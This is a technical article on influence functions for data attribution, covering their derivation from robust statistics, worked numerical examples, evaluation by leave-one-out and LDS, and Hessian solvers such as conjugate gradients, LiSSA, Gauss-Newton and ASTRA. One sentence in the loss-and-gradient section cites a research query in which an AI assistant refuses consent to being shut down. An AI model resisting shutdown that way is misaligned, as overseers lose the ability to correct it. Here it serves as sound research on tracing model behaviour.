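# Influence functions: tracing model behaviour and reconstructed data back to training examples

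## What an influence function measures and how it is derived

An influence function estimates how a trained statistical or machine-learning model would change if one example in its training data had counted for slightly more or less. It comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. In machine learning, its main use is data attribution, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines as measuring the influence of each item of training data on a chosen behaviour of the model. An item can be as small as a fragment of a word or as large as a whole dataset, but most work concerns single examples, such as a labelled photograph or a passage of text.

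An influence function estimates how a model would have behaved without a given training example. This can be measured directly by deleting the example, retraining the model, and comparing the two models. Doing so for every example would mean retraining the model once per example, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, call computationally prohibitive for large datasets. An influence function replaces each retraining with a calculation on the existing model. The same calculation also covers additions. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, ask how a language model's behaviour would change if a given passage were added to its training set.

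### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the symbol θ stands for collectively. A small statistical model may have one parameter and a large language model has billions. A training example z usually consists of an input x and the answer y that the model should give. The loss L(z, θ) is a number that measures how badly the model does on z when its parameters are θ. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

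R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

The symbol θ̂ denotes the parameters at which this search ends.

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on z changes as that parameter increases. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero. Each example has a direction in which moving the parameters would lower its loss, and these directions cancel out.

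The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the parameters. It describes how sharply the loss curves, meaning how quickly its slopes change as the parameters move. With p parameters, H has p rows and p columns. A Jacobian is the table of first derivatives of a function with several outputs. The gradient of the average loss is a function with p outputs, and its Jacobian with respect to the parameters is the Hessian.

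A convex loss has no separate valleys, and a strictly convex loss has at most one lowest point. If the loss curves upwards in every direction at that point, the Hessian H is positive definite and therefore has an inverse, H⁻¹.

The last ingredient is the query, the model output or test example to be explained. For an image classifier, it might be a test photograph and its label. For a language model, it is a prompt and a completion. One query used by Grosse and colleagues is a message asking an AI assistant whether it consents to being shut down, followed by the assistant's refusal. The loss on such a query is low when the model assigns the completion a high probability, so a training example that "helps" the query makes that completion more likely, whether or not that completion is desirable.

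### From robust statistics to machine learning

The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the influence function to study how far one observation can distort an estimate. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018) of Hampel describes it as the approximate effect on an estimate of inserting, deleting or modifying a single observation. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which is any rule that turns data into a number. The derivative is taken with respect to the data. To derive it, one mixes a small share ε of the single value z into the data, measures how much the estimate moves, divides by ε, and lets ε shrink to zero. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022), following a later textbook by Hampel and others, calls this a directional derivative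 towards a distribution that has all its weight on z.

For the ordinary mean, the influence of a value z is z minus the mean. This has no upper limit, so a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount. The median resists such values because its influence function is bounded. Hampel's central problem was to find the most precise estimator among those whose influence stays below a fixed bound.

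A second line of work began in linear regression, and was concerned more with inspecting a particular dataset than with designing estimators. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one data point is removed, relative to the statistical uncertainty about those coefficients. Statisticians now call this measure Cook's distance. Cook showed that it can be calculated from the fit to the full data, without running a separate regression for every deleted point. One of Cook's examples, which used economic data for 1947 to 1962, shows that the worst-fitting point need not be the most influential. The year 1956 lay farthest from the fitted relationship after adjusting for the varying precision of the residuals, but removing it would have barely changed the coefficients. The most influential year was 1951, which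 would not have stood out on either of the customary warning signs.

Cook and Weisberg's *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* joined the two lines of work in 1980. Datasets were small then, and one example in the paper fitted 10 parameters to 24 observations. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought the method to modern machine learning. It applied the method to a handwritten-digit classifier with 55,000 training images and 7,840 parameters, and to convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition models of the time. Koh and Liang computed the classical formula using methods that never write out the Hessian. They also argued that the results stay informative for models that violate the theory's assumptions, a claim that much of the later literature disputes or refines.

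### Deriving the influence score

The derivation that Koh and Liang give starts by attaching an adjustable weight to one training example. Add ε times the loss on z to the average loss, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimise the new total:

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

When ε = 0, this is the original problem, so θ(0) = θ̂. When ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's contribution to the average, leaving the objective for training without z. The remaining sum is still divided by n rather than n − 1, but a constant factor does not change which θ minimizes it.

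At the minimum of the new total its gradient must be zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This condition defines θ(ε) only implicitly. To get an explicit answer, write Δ for the change θ(ε) − θ̂ and replace both gradients by their first-order expansions around θ̂, that is, by their values at θ̂ plus their rates of change times Δ:

∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

Here ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the table of second derivatives of the loss on z alone. The first term vanishes, because θ̂ minimises R. Solving for Δ gives

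Δ ≈ −[H + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)]⁻¹ ε ∇L(z, θ̂)

For a very small ε, the ε inside the bracket alters the result only by an amount of order ε². Dropping it leaves

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Extra weight on z therefore moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss on z, rescaled and redirected by H⁻¹, which lowers that loss. Koh and Liang also describe the calculation as a single Newton step, which approximates the loss surface by a quadratic bowl and moves to its minimum. They acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives the same expression using the implicit function theorem, which guarantees under suitable conditions that θ(ε) exists near ε = 0 and changes smoothly there.

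The chain rule then carries the parameter change over to the query q. The loss on the query changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the movement of the parameters:

dL(q, θ(ε))/dε at ε = 0 is −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T turns the column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number. Setting ε = −1/n for removal cancels the minus sign:

(query loss without z) − (query loss with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

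The influence score of z on q is ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), the product on the right without the factor 1/n. A positive score means that removing z would raise the query's loss, and a negative score means that removing it would lower the loss. Papers use two sign conventions. Koh and Liang, and Zhu and Cangelosi after them, keep the minus sign of the derivative, so an example that lowers the query's loss gets a negative score. *RelatIF* (2020), a paper on choosing explanatory training examples, defines the score with the positive sign.

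An example can also serve as its own query. Its self-influence, ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), divided by n, estimates how much higher the model's loss on z would be if z had not been in the training data. Self-influence cannot be negative when the Hessian is positive definite. Koh and Liang rank training examples by self-influence to choose which labels a person should check for errors. This requires no test data.

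### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, θ̂ = 4. The gradient of the loss on z at θ̂ is θ̂ − z, and the second derivative is 1 for every example, so H = 1.

If we remove the 10, whose gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, the predicted change in the parameter is (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5, which takes θ from 4 to 2.5. The true new value is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

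If the query is the value 1, its gradient is 4 − 1 = 3. The influence score of the 10 on this query is 3 × 1 × (−6) = −18, and dividing by 4 gives a predicted loss change of −4.5. The loss actually falls from ½ × 3² = 4.5 to ½ × 1² = 0.5, a change of −4. The same calculation for each of the four examples gives the following.

| Example removed | Gradient | Influence score on the query 1 | Predicted loss change | True loss change |
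|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | −6 | −18 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The predictions have the right signs and order but the wrong sizes, because of two separate approximations. One is that the derivation dropped the term ε∇²L(z). Removing the 10 also removes its curvature, so the three remaining examples constrain the parameter less than four did. Restoring the term changes H from 1 to 1 − ¼ = ¾, and the predicted shift becomes −1.5 ÷ ¾ = −2, which is exact.

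The other approximation is the chain-rule step, which treats the query's loss as a straight line with slope 3, although the actual loss flattens as θ approaches 1. On the query 1 the two errors partly offset each other, since the predicted shift is too small but the straight line overstates how much the loss falls per unit of shift. On the query 10 both errors make the prediction too low. The self-influence of the 10 is (−6) × (−6) = 36, which predicts that removing it raises the loss by 9, while the true increase is 14.

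Both errors shrink as the dataset grows, because removing an example changes its weight by 1/n and the formula is accurate for small changes of weight. If we copy the four numbers 25 times, n becomes 100 while the mean and the Hessian stay the same. Removing a single 10 then gives a predicted shift of −0.06 and a true shift of −0.0606. On the query 10, the predicted loss increase is 0.36 and the true one is about 0.365. For a mean, the relative error in the predicted shift is exactly 1/n.

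A large n does not always make the approximation accurate. Cook's exact formula for regression makes the same correction by dividing by 1 − v, where v measures how strongly the fit at a data point depends on that point's own value. For the mean, v is 1/n. In a regression with p coefficients, the values of v add up to p, so they average p/n, but a point that alone determines some coefficient has a v close to 1 however many other points there are. The approximation is therefore most accurate when the examples far outnumber the parameters and the fit at each example depends little on that example's own value.

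### What the inverse Hessian adds

With one parameter and H = 1, an influence score is the product of two gradients. With many parameters, it would be simpler, and take much less compute, to use the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product is high when the query and the training example would move the parameters in similar directions. The inverse Hessian corrects it for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move in each direction.

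Suppose the average loss curves sharply along one direction in parameter space, with curvature 10, and gently along another, with curvature 0.1. Two training examples have gradients of length 1, one along each direction, and each is paired with a query that has the same gradient. Plain gradient similarity is 1 for both pairs, but the influence score is 0.1 in the sharply curved direction and 10 in the gently curved one. Moving the parameters in the sharply curved direction would raise the loss on many other examples, so adding or removing one example changes little. In the gently curved direction, the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, so one example can shift them a long way. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z.

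They show the effect with logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a function σ that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the influence score works out as

y_q y · σ(−y_q θᵀx_q) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x

The factor σ(−y θᵀx) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer on the training example. If the model gives the correct label of an image 99 per cent probability, the factor is 0.01. If it gives the correct label only 40 per cent, the factor is 0.6, so badly fitted examples get more weight. Deng and colleagues note that some researchers criticize the method for this, because it ranks confidently predicted examples as unimportant almost regardless of their content.

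With H⁻¹ included, the influence function can show that a training image hurts the model's prediction on a test image of the same digit. Without it, every training 7 would seem to help the model recognise a test 7 and every training 1 would seem to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the product of two images. Koh and Liang found that many of the harmful training images were 7s. Weighted by H⁻¹, these were so unlike the test image that training on them made the model less likely to classify it as a 7. In a search for the most similar training images, they would have appeared as supporting evidence.

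### Changing a training input instead of removing it

Removal is not the only counterfactual of interest. A researcher may ask what would have happened if a training example had been slightly different: a photograph with a few altered pixels, say, or a patient record with another age. Koh and Liang handle this by moving weight from the original example z = (x, y) to a changed version z′ = (x + δ, y). They add ε L(z′, θ) − ε L(z, θ) to the average loss and repeat the derivation. Moving the full weight of one example, ε = 1/n, gives

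Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)]

The change δ does not have to be small here. The same expression applies to replacing one word or label with another, because the weight, not the input, varies continuously.

If the input is continuous and δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is itself approximately linear in δ:

∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ [∇x∇θL(z, θ̂)] δ

The matrix ∇x∇θL is a mixed derivative: differentiate the loss once with respect to the parameters and once with respect to the input. It has a row for every parameter and a column for every input feature, and each entry gives the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as one feature changes. Substituting it and applying the chain rule gives the change in the query's loss:

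(change in query loss) ≈ −(1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇x∇θL(z, θ̂)] δ

The expression to the left of δ is a row of numbers, one for each feature of the training example. Large entries correspond to the features that most affect the query's loss, and the row gives the direction in which a small change to the example would raise that loss fastest.

In the four-number example, the parameter gradient is θ − z, so its derivative with respect to the input is −1. Changing the 10 to an 11 should move θ by −(1/4) × 1 × (−1) × 1 = +0.25, and the mean does rise from 4 to 4.25. The prediction is exact this time because the number of examples and their total curvature stay the same. For the query 1, the predicted loss change is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the true change is 0.78. They differ only because the prediction treats the query's loss as a straight line.

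Koh and Liang used the two forms together on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The training data included 24 children under ten. They deliberately distorted it by deleting 20 children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of them, the four training children were the most influential of about 20,000 patients, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The child who had not returned to hospital had a large positive score, and the other three had large negative scores. The input-change form then showed that the feature recording whether a patient was a child contributed significantly to those scores. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed this, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients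 than that feature.

### The assumptions and where deep networks break them

The derivation makes four assumptions. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large parameters satisfies all four, but deep neural networks usually break at least three.

The derivation assumes that training has converged, so that the gradient of the average loss, ∇R(θ̂), is zero and drops out. In practice engineers stop training early to save computation or to prevent the network from fitting noise. Koh and Liang's convolutional network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 reduced its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. They show that near a minimum the remaining gradient adds the same constant to the parameter change for every example, so it distorts comparisons between examples less than it distorts absolute predictions.

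The minimum must also be unique, because otherwise "the model trained without z" could refer to any of several models. Bae and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than training examples has many equally good minima, and that the one training reaches depends on the random starting values and the path training takes. The influence function describes only the neighbourhood of the minimum that training found.

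The loss must also have first and second derivatives. Many networks violate this requirement because they contain rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero, creating a kink at zero. This is the mildest of the violations. A designer can choose smooth components instead, and Koh and Liang show for a related loss with a kink that one can keep the trained parameters and use a smooth approximation when calculating influence.

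Finally, the Hessian must be positive definite. In a network it often has eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) that are zero or negative. If any eigenvalue is zero, H⁻¹ does not exist, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the predicted movement along its direction. Tiny positive eigenvalues are also a problem because their inverses are enormous and can dominate the score. The usual fixes are damping, which adds a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to H and so raises every eigenvalue by λ, and replacing H with a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. Both change the quantity that the score estimates. Deng and colleagues report that the accuracy of influence functions is sensitive to the choice of λ and falls considerably when λ is too small.

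### Two measures of accuracy

The derivation does not strictly apply to deep networks, so its accuracy there has to be tested by experiment. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, in which a researcher retrains the model without z, measures how much the query's loss has changed, and compares that change with the influence score divided by n. After doing this for many examples, the researcher can plot predicted against measured changes or compute their correlation. The last two columns of the first table above show this comparison for four examples. The test is unambiguous for a strictly convex model because the retrained parameters are unique. For a network, the result depends on whether retraining starts from new random values or from the parameters already found, and removing one example among many thousands may change the loss by less than a new random start does.

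Removing a single training example has a small effect, so the linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests an attribution method by removing many examples at once. Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) sets out the procedure. An evaluator draws M random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of the examples, trains the model on each subset R times with different random seeds, and averages the query's measured outcome over the seeds. The evaluator then predicts the outcome for each subset by adding up the scores that the attribution method gives to the examples in it, and computes the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M measured outcomes. This rank correlation is 1 when the two orders agree perfectly, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse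 of the other. The LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines it in the same way and treats the measured outcome as an expectation over the randomness of training.

This requires M × R complete training runs. The 2024 paper used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 queries. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

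The four numbers have six subsets of size two, few enough to check by hand. A positive influence score means a lower loss on the query, so the subset with the highest total score should have the lowest loss. Each predicted loss in the table is the full model's loss of 4.5 plus one quarter of the total score of the two removed examples.

| Training subset | Sum of influence scores | Predicted loss on the query 1 | Measured loss |
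|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 1, 3 | 12 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 3 | 9 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| 1, 10 | −9 | 6.75 | 10.125 |
| 2, 10 | −12 | 7.50 | 12.50 |
| 3, 10 | −15 | 8.25 | 15.125 |

The predicted order is perfect, so the LDS for this query is 1, but the predicted loss for the last subset is little more than half the measured one. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that a rank correlation stays the same under any transformation that preserves order, so it cannot show whether predicted changes have the right magnitude. The order is enough for deciding which training examples to inspect first, but a claim about how much a model's loss would rise without certain data also requires accurate magnitudes, which a high LDS does not establish.

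## Solving for influence with Hessian-vector and Jacobian-vector products

The influence score ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) cannot be computed as written for a large network. Koh and Liang give the number of operations as O(np² + p³), ignoring constant factors. The np² term comes from forming the Hessian, because each of the n training examples contributes p² second derivatives, and the p³ term comes from inverting it. For their digit classifier, np² is about 3.4 trillion and p³ about 0.5 trillion, which an ordinary computer can manage. But a network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a quintillion (10¹⁸) entries, and Rahimi (2026) points out in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* that even the largest data centres could not store it.

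### One solve per query

The score uses H⁻¹ only in a product with a gradient, so the inverse itself is unnecessary. Because H is symmetric, H⁻¹ can multiply either of the two gradients first. It is far cheaper to start with the query's:

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q), and then the influence score of z is s · ∇L(z)

Finding s means solving Hs = ∇L(q). This is the hard part, but one solution works for every training example. A pass through the training data then computes each example's gradient and its dot product with s, which takes O(np) time. Applying H⁻¹ to the training gradients instead would take n solves. The same s also gives the influence of small changes to training inputs, using a product with the mixed derivatives instead of the dot product. Self-influence, however, needs a separate solve for every example.

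### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Solvers for Hs = v need only products of H with vectors, and a program can compute these without the matrix. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, starts from the fact that the Hessian describes how the gradient changes. If the parameters move a small distance c along a vector v, then

∇R(θ + cv) = ∇R(θ) + c Hv + terms of order c²

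Subtracting the two gradients and dividing by c therefore gives roughly Hv, and requires computing two gradients. A small c causes rounding errors, because the computer loses digits of cv when it adds it to the much larger θ, and loses more when it subtracts two almost identical gradients. If c is large, the terms of order c² make the estimate inaccurate.

Pearlmutter avoids both problems by taking the limit. Hv is exactly the derivative of ∇R(θ + cv) with respect to c at c = 0. To compute it, one extends the program that calculates the gradient so that it also calculates each quantity's rate of change with c. The rate of change of θ is v, and the other rates follow from the usual rules for differentiating sums, products and nested functions.

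Suppose a network has two weights, a = 1 and b = 2, with output m = ab and loss ½m². To multiply the Hessian of the loss by v = (1, 0), we let a grow at rate 1 while b stays fixed.

| Quantity | Value | Rate of change along v |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 0 |
| Output m = ab | 2 | 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2 |
| Slope of the loss for a, which is mb | 4 | 2 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 4 |
| Slope of the loss for b, which is ma | 2 | 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 |

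The last two rates give Hv = (4, 4). This matches the first column of the full Hessian, which has rows (4, 4) and (4, 1). The calculation never produced the remaining entry, 1.

Every line of the gradient program gains one companion line, so the total computation is a small multiple of the gradient's, or O(p) for one example and O(np) for the whole training set. Modern software adds the companion lines through automatic differentiation, which splits a calculation into elementary operations and applies the chain rule to each. It has two modes. Forward mode computes a Jacobian-vector product, the rate at which every output of a function changes when its inputs move along v. Reverse mode, called backpropagation in machine learning, computes a vector-Jacobian product, the rate at which one weighted sum of the outputs changes with each input. According to the documentation of JAX, a numerical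 library for Python, either product takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function. Forward mode stores nothing for later, but the memory for reverse mode grows with the depth of the calculation. A Hessian-vector product can be computed by applying forward mode to a gradient that reverse mode computes. In the documentation's test on a function of 1,200 inputs, this took 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 38 milliseconds for building the whole Hessian and then multiplying.

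The ratio also holds on real networks. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, a machine-learning conference's blog site, timed an image network (ResNet34) and two transformers (a vision transformer and the language model BERT). With the JAX library, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient on all three. With the PyTorch library, it took four to five times as long on the two transformers, because the PyTorch functions involved were immature, according to the post.

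### Conjugate gradients

When H is positive definite, solving Hs = v is the same as minimizing ½sᵀHs − vᵀs. Conjugate gradients is the standard way to do this using only Hessian-vector products. It keeps a guess s, the residual e = v − Hs, and a search direction d. It starts with s = 0 and d = e = v, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute Hd, the only expensive operation.
2. Set the step length α = eᵀe / dᵀHd, which leads to the lowest point along d.
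3. Replace s by s + αd and e by e − αHd.
4. Let β be the new eᵀe divided by the old one, and replace d by e + βd, a direction in which the next step will not undo the previous ones.

The earlier example had a loss with curvature 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. If v = (1, 1), the solution is (0.1, 10). The first iteration uses a step length of 2/10.1 and reaches about (0.2, 0.2), which is twice the correct value in the sharply curved direction and 2 per cent of it in the gently curved one. The second iteration reaches (0.1, 10) exactly.

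With p parameters and perfect arithmetic, the method finishes within p iterations, though Koh and Liang note that far fewer usually give a good approximation. The number needed depends on the condition number, the ratio of the Hessian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. This ratio is 100 in the example and notoriously large in deep networks. If the Hessian is not positive definite, one can minimise the squared length of Hs − v instead, but Pearlmutter warns that this squares the condition number, which would turn 100 into 10,000.

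Each iteration also requires multiplying a vector by the full Hessian, which takes a pass through all n training examples. Estimating the product from a random batch would take less computation, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that conjugate gradients tends to perform poorly with such noisy estimates.

Rahimi's method solves the damped system exactly, without iteration. It rewrites the system as a larger, sparse one whose non-zero blocks link only neighbouring layers, then solves that with one forward and one backward sweep through the network. The number of operations grows linearly with the number of layers but with the cube of the number of parameters in a layer. The method therefore suits networks with many narrow layers, while modern networks mostly have fewer, wider ones. A single layer with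 a million parameters would take around 10¹⁸ operations.

### The stochastic series method

Koh and Liang found another method much faster in practice. It comes from LiSSA, an optimisation algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues, and most papers on influence use the name for this one component. It rests on the geometric series. For a number h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

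The same holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie in that range. We can multiply the series by v and sum it one term at a time by starting with s = v and repeatedly replacing s with v + (I − H)s. With H = 0.5 and v = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, and the error halves at every step.

Replacing H at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen training example saves computation. Suppose that half the examples have curvature 0.9 and half 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The first step then gives either 1.1 or 1.9, which average to 1.5, the value the average Hessian gives. Because each step draws a fresh example, the expected value stays correct at every later step. To reduce the noise, Koh and Liang averaged the results of several runs. With r runs of t steps, scoring all training examples for one query takes O(np + rtp) operations, where np is the final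 pass through the training gradients. On the digit classifier, they used 10 runs of 5,000 steps, or 50,000 single-example products. One iteration of conjugate gradients on the same data needs 55,000, one for each training image. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

The restriction on the eigenvalues causes most of the difficulty. With a curvature of 10, the estimates run 1, −8, 73 and diverge. Multiplying H by a small number α and correcting for it in the answer fixes this, but it also shrinks the curvatures that were already small. If α = 0.1, curvatures of 10 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.01. The series converges immediately for the curvature of 1. For 0.01, the true value is 100, but a hundred steps take the estimate only from 1 to about 64, and reaching 99 takes about 460 steps. The error that Zhu and Cangelosi derive for a truncated series is the sum of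 the omitted terms, which after a hundred steps is 0.99¹⁰¹/0.01, or about 36. A worse condition number means more steps, and Wang and colleagues report that the method may need thousands of iterations for each query.

Researchers disagree about why LiSSA often gives poor estimates. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes this to the random choice of training examples and proposes choosing them more carefully. Wang and colleagues put more weight on slow convergence. The two explanations are compatible, but better sampling cannot fix slow convergence. The example with curvature 0.01 involved no randomness, and the answer was still 36 per cent too low.

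### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

Both solvers fail if H has a negative eigenvalue. The bowl then has no lowest point, and the series grows without limit because 1 − h is greater than 1. Even the two-weight network's Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, with eigenvalues of about 6.8 and −1.8. Most work on neural networks therefore replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G.

To define G, split the calculation of the loss into two stages: the parameters determine the network's outputs y, and the outputs determine the loss. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_y the small table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For one training example, the chain rule gives

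∇²L = Jᵀ H_y J + Σⱼ (∂L/∂yⱼ) ∇²yⱼ

The Gauss-Newton Hessian G is the average of Jᵀ H_y J over the training data, without the last term. Dropping that term treats the outputs as linear functions of the parameters, so all the curvature comes from the loss. This adds little error when the model fits well, because ∂L/∂yⱼ is then close to zero. For any vector v, vᵀGv is an average of terms (Jv)ᵀ H_y (Jv), which can't be negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and the standard classification loss are. G then has no negative eigenvalues, even if the network is highly nonlinear.

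Multiplying G by a vector takes three operations, which *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses inside LiSSA. In the two-weight network, J is (2, 1), because the output ab rises at rate b = 2 with a and at rate a = 1 with b, and H_y is 1. For v = (1, 0):

1. A Jacobian-vector product gives Jv = 2, the rate at which the output changes when the parameters move along v.
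2. Multiplying by H_y leaves 2.
3. A vector-Jacobian product carries this back to the parameters: Jᵀ × 2 = (4, 2).

The middle step takes little compute because H_y has only as many rows as the network has outputs. For a classifier that assigns probabilities π to its classes, H_y is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where diag(π) is the matrix with π on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the model is nearly certain of one class, every entry of H_y is close to zero. Examples that the network classifies confidently therefore add almost no curvature to G, and a well-trained classifier can have many nearly flat directions.

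### What damping does to flat directions

In the two-weight network, G has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), and its eigenvalues are 5 and 0. The flat direction is (1, −2), because raising a slightly and lowering b by twice as much leaves ab unchanged to first order. G therefore has no inverse, but damping it with any positive λ makes G + λI invertible. The original Hessian would need a λ above 1.8, which is large enough to distort the result in the other direction too. Koh and Liang damped the Hessian itself, using λ = 0.01 for a convolutional network whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues.

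Along a direction with curvature σ, the exact inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/σ and the damped inverse by 1/(σ + λ). Damping therefore barely changes the multiplier when σ is much greater than λ, but brings it close to 1/λ whenever σ is much smaller. Stopping LiSSA early has a similar effect, as the table shows for a hundred steps without damping.

| Curvature | Exact inverse | Inverse with damping of 0.01 | LiSSA after 100 steps |
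|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 64 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91 | 96 |
| 0 | none | 100 | 101 |

Wang and colleagues work out that stopping after J steps with scaling factor α is roughly the same as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, which for a hundred steps and α = 1 is 0.01. The match is close for flat directions but looser in the middle of the range, where an added damping of about 0.006 would reproduce the 64. A researcher who sets λ to 0.001 and stops LiSSA after a hundred steps has in effect used a λ of about 0.011, and someone who runs it for longer will get different scores from the same formula.

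Damping lowers the condition number, which makes the equations easier to solve. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, a λ of 0.1 reduces the condition number from 100 to about 50. Damping also moves the score towards plain gradient similarity. If λ is far larger than every curvature, G + λI is nearly λI, and ranking by influence becomes ranking by the dot product of the two gradients. LiSSA's first estimate of s is the query gradient itself, so it starts from this same ranking. Damping also changes which retraining experiment the score approximates, which the section on removing examples covers.

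### Faster solving with a stored approximation

Wang and colleagues built a solver, ASTRA, to reach the flat directions sooner. It combines the series method with EK-FAC, an approximation that stores each layer's curvature as two small matrices with corrected eigenvalues. EK-FAC can be inverted cheaply, but its simplifying assumptions leave an error that more computing time does not reduce. The series method has no such floor but is slow. ASTRA uses the EK-FAC matrix, P, to correct the size and direction of each step:

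s ← s − α (P + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)s − ∇L(q)]

The term in square brackets is the remaining error, which the solver estimates from a random batch of training examples. Starting from s = 0 with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve on it. The stored matrix, known as a preconditioner, does not have to be accurate. Suppose the true curvatures are 10 and 0.1, the stored ones are 8 and 0.2, λ is zero and the query gradient is (1, 1). In the flat direction, where the answer is 10, the successive estimates are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375. The error halves at each step even though the stored curvature is twice the true one. The speed now depends on the ratio of true to stored curvature, here 1.25 and 0.5, rather than on the true curvatures alone.

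The experiments covered seven combinations of data and model. Two used small regression datasets, three used fully connected networks on images of digits or clothing, one used the convolutional network ResNet-9 on 3,072 CIFAR-10 photographs, and one used GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages of Wikipedia text. The measured outcomes for the LDS came from training each model on 100 random halves of its training data, 10 to 100 times per half, for a total of 41,000 runs across the seven combinations. ASTRA took 300 steps per query for GPT-2 and 200 for the other models.

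ASTRA's influence scores reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several separately trained models. They beat EK-FAC's in almost every setting. The largest gain was on the convolutional network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC's reached 0.25. EK-FAC needs two further assumptions for convolutional layers, so its stored curvature is least accurate there. Both methods used the same formula and damping and differed only in how accurately they computed s, so the comparison isolates the solver's effect well.

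ASTRA was also easier to run than the plain series. It usually converged within 200 steps, and one step size, α = 0.01, worked in all four settings where Wang and colleagues compared the two. The best step size for the plain series ranged from 0.01 to 1, and the plain series' LDS was very sensitive to step size.

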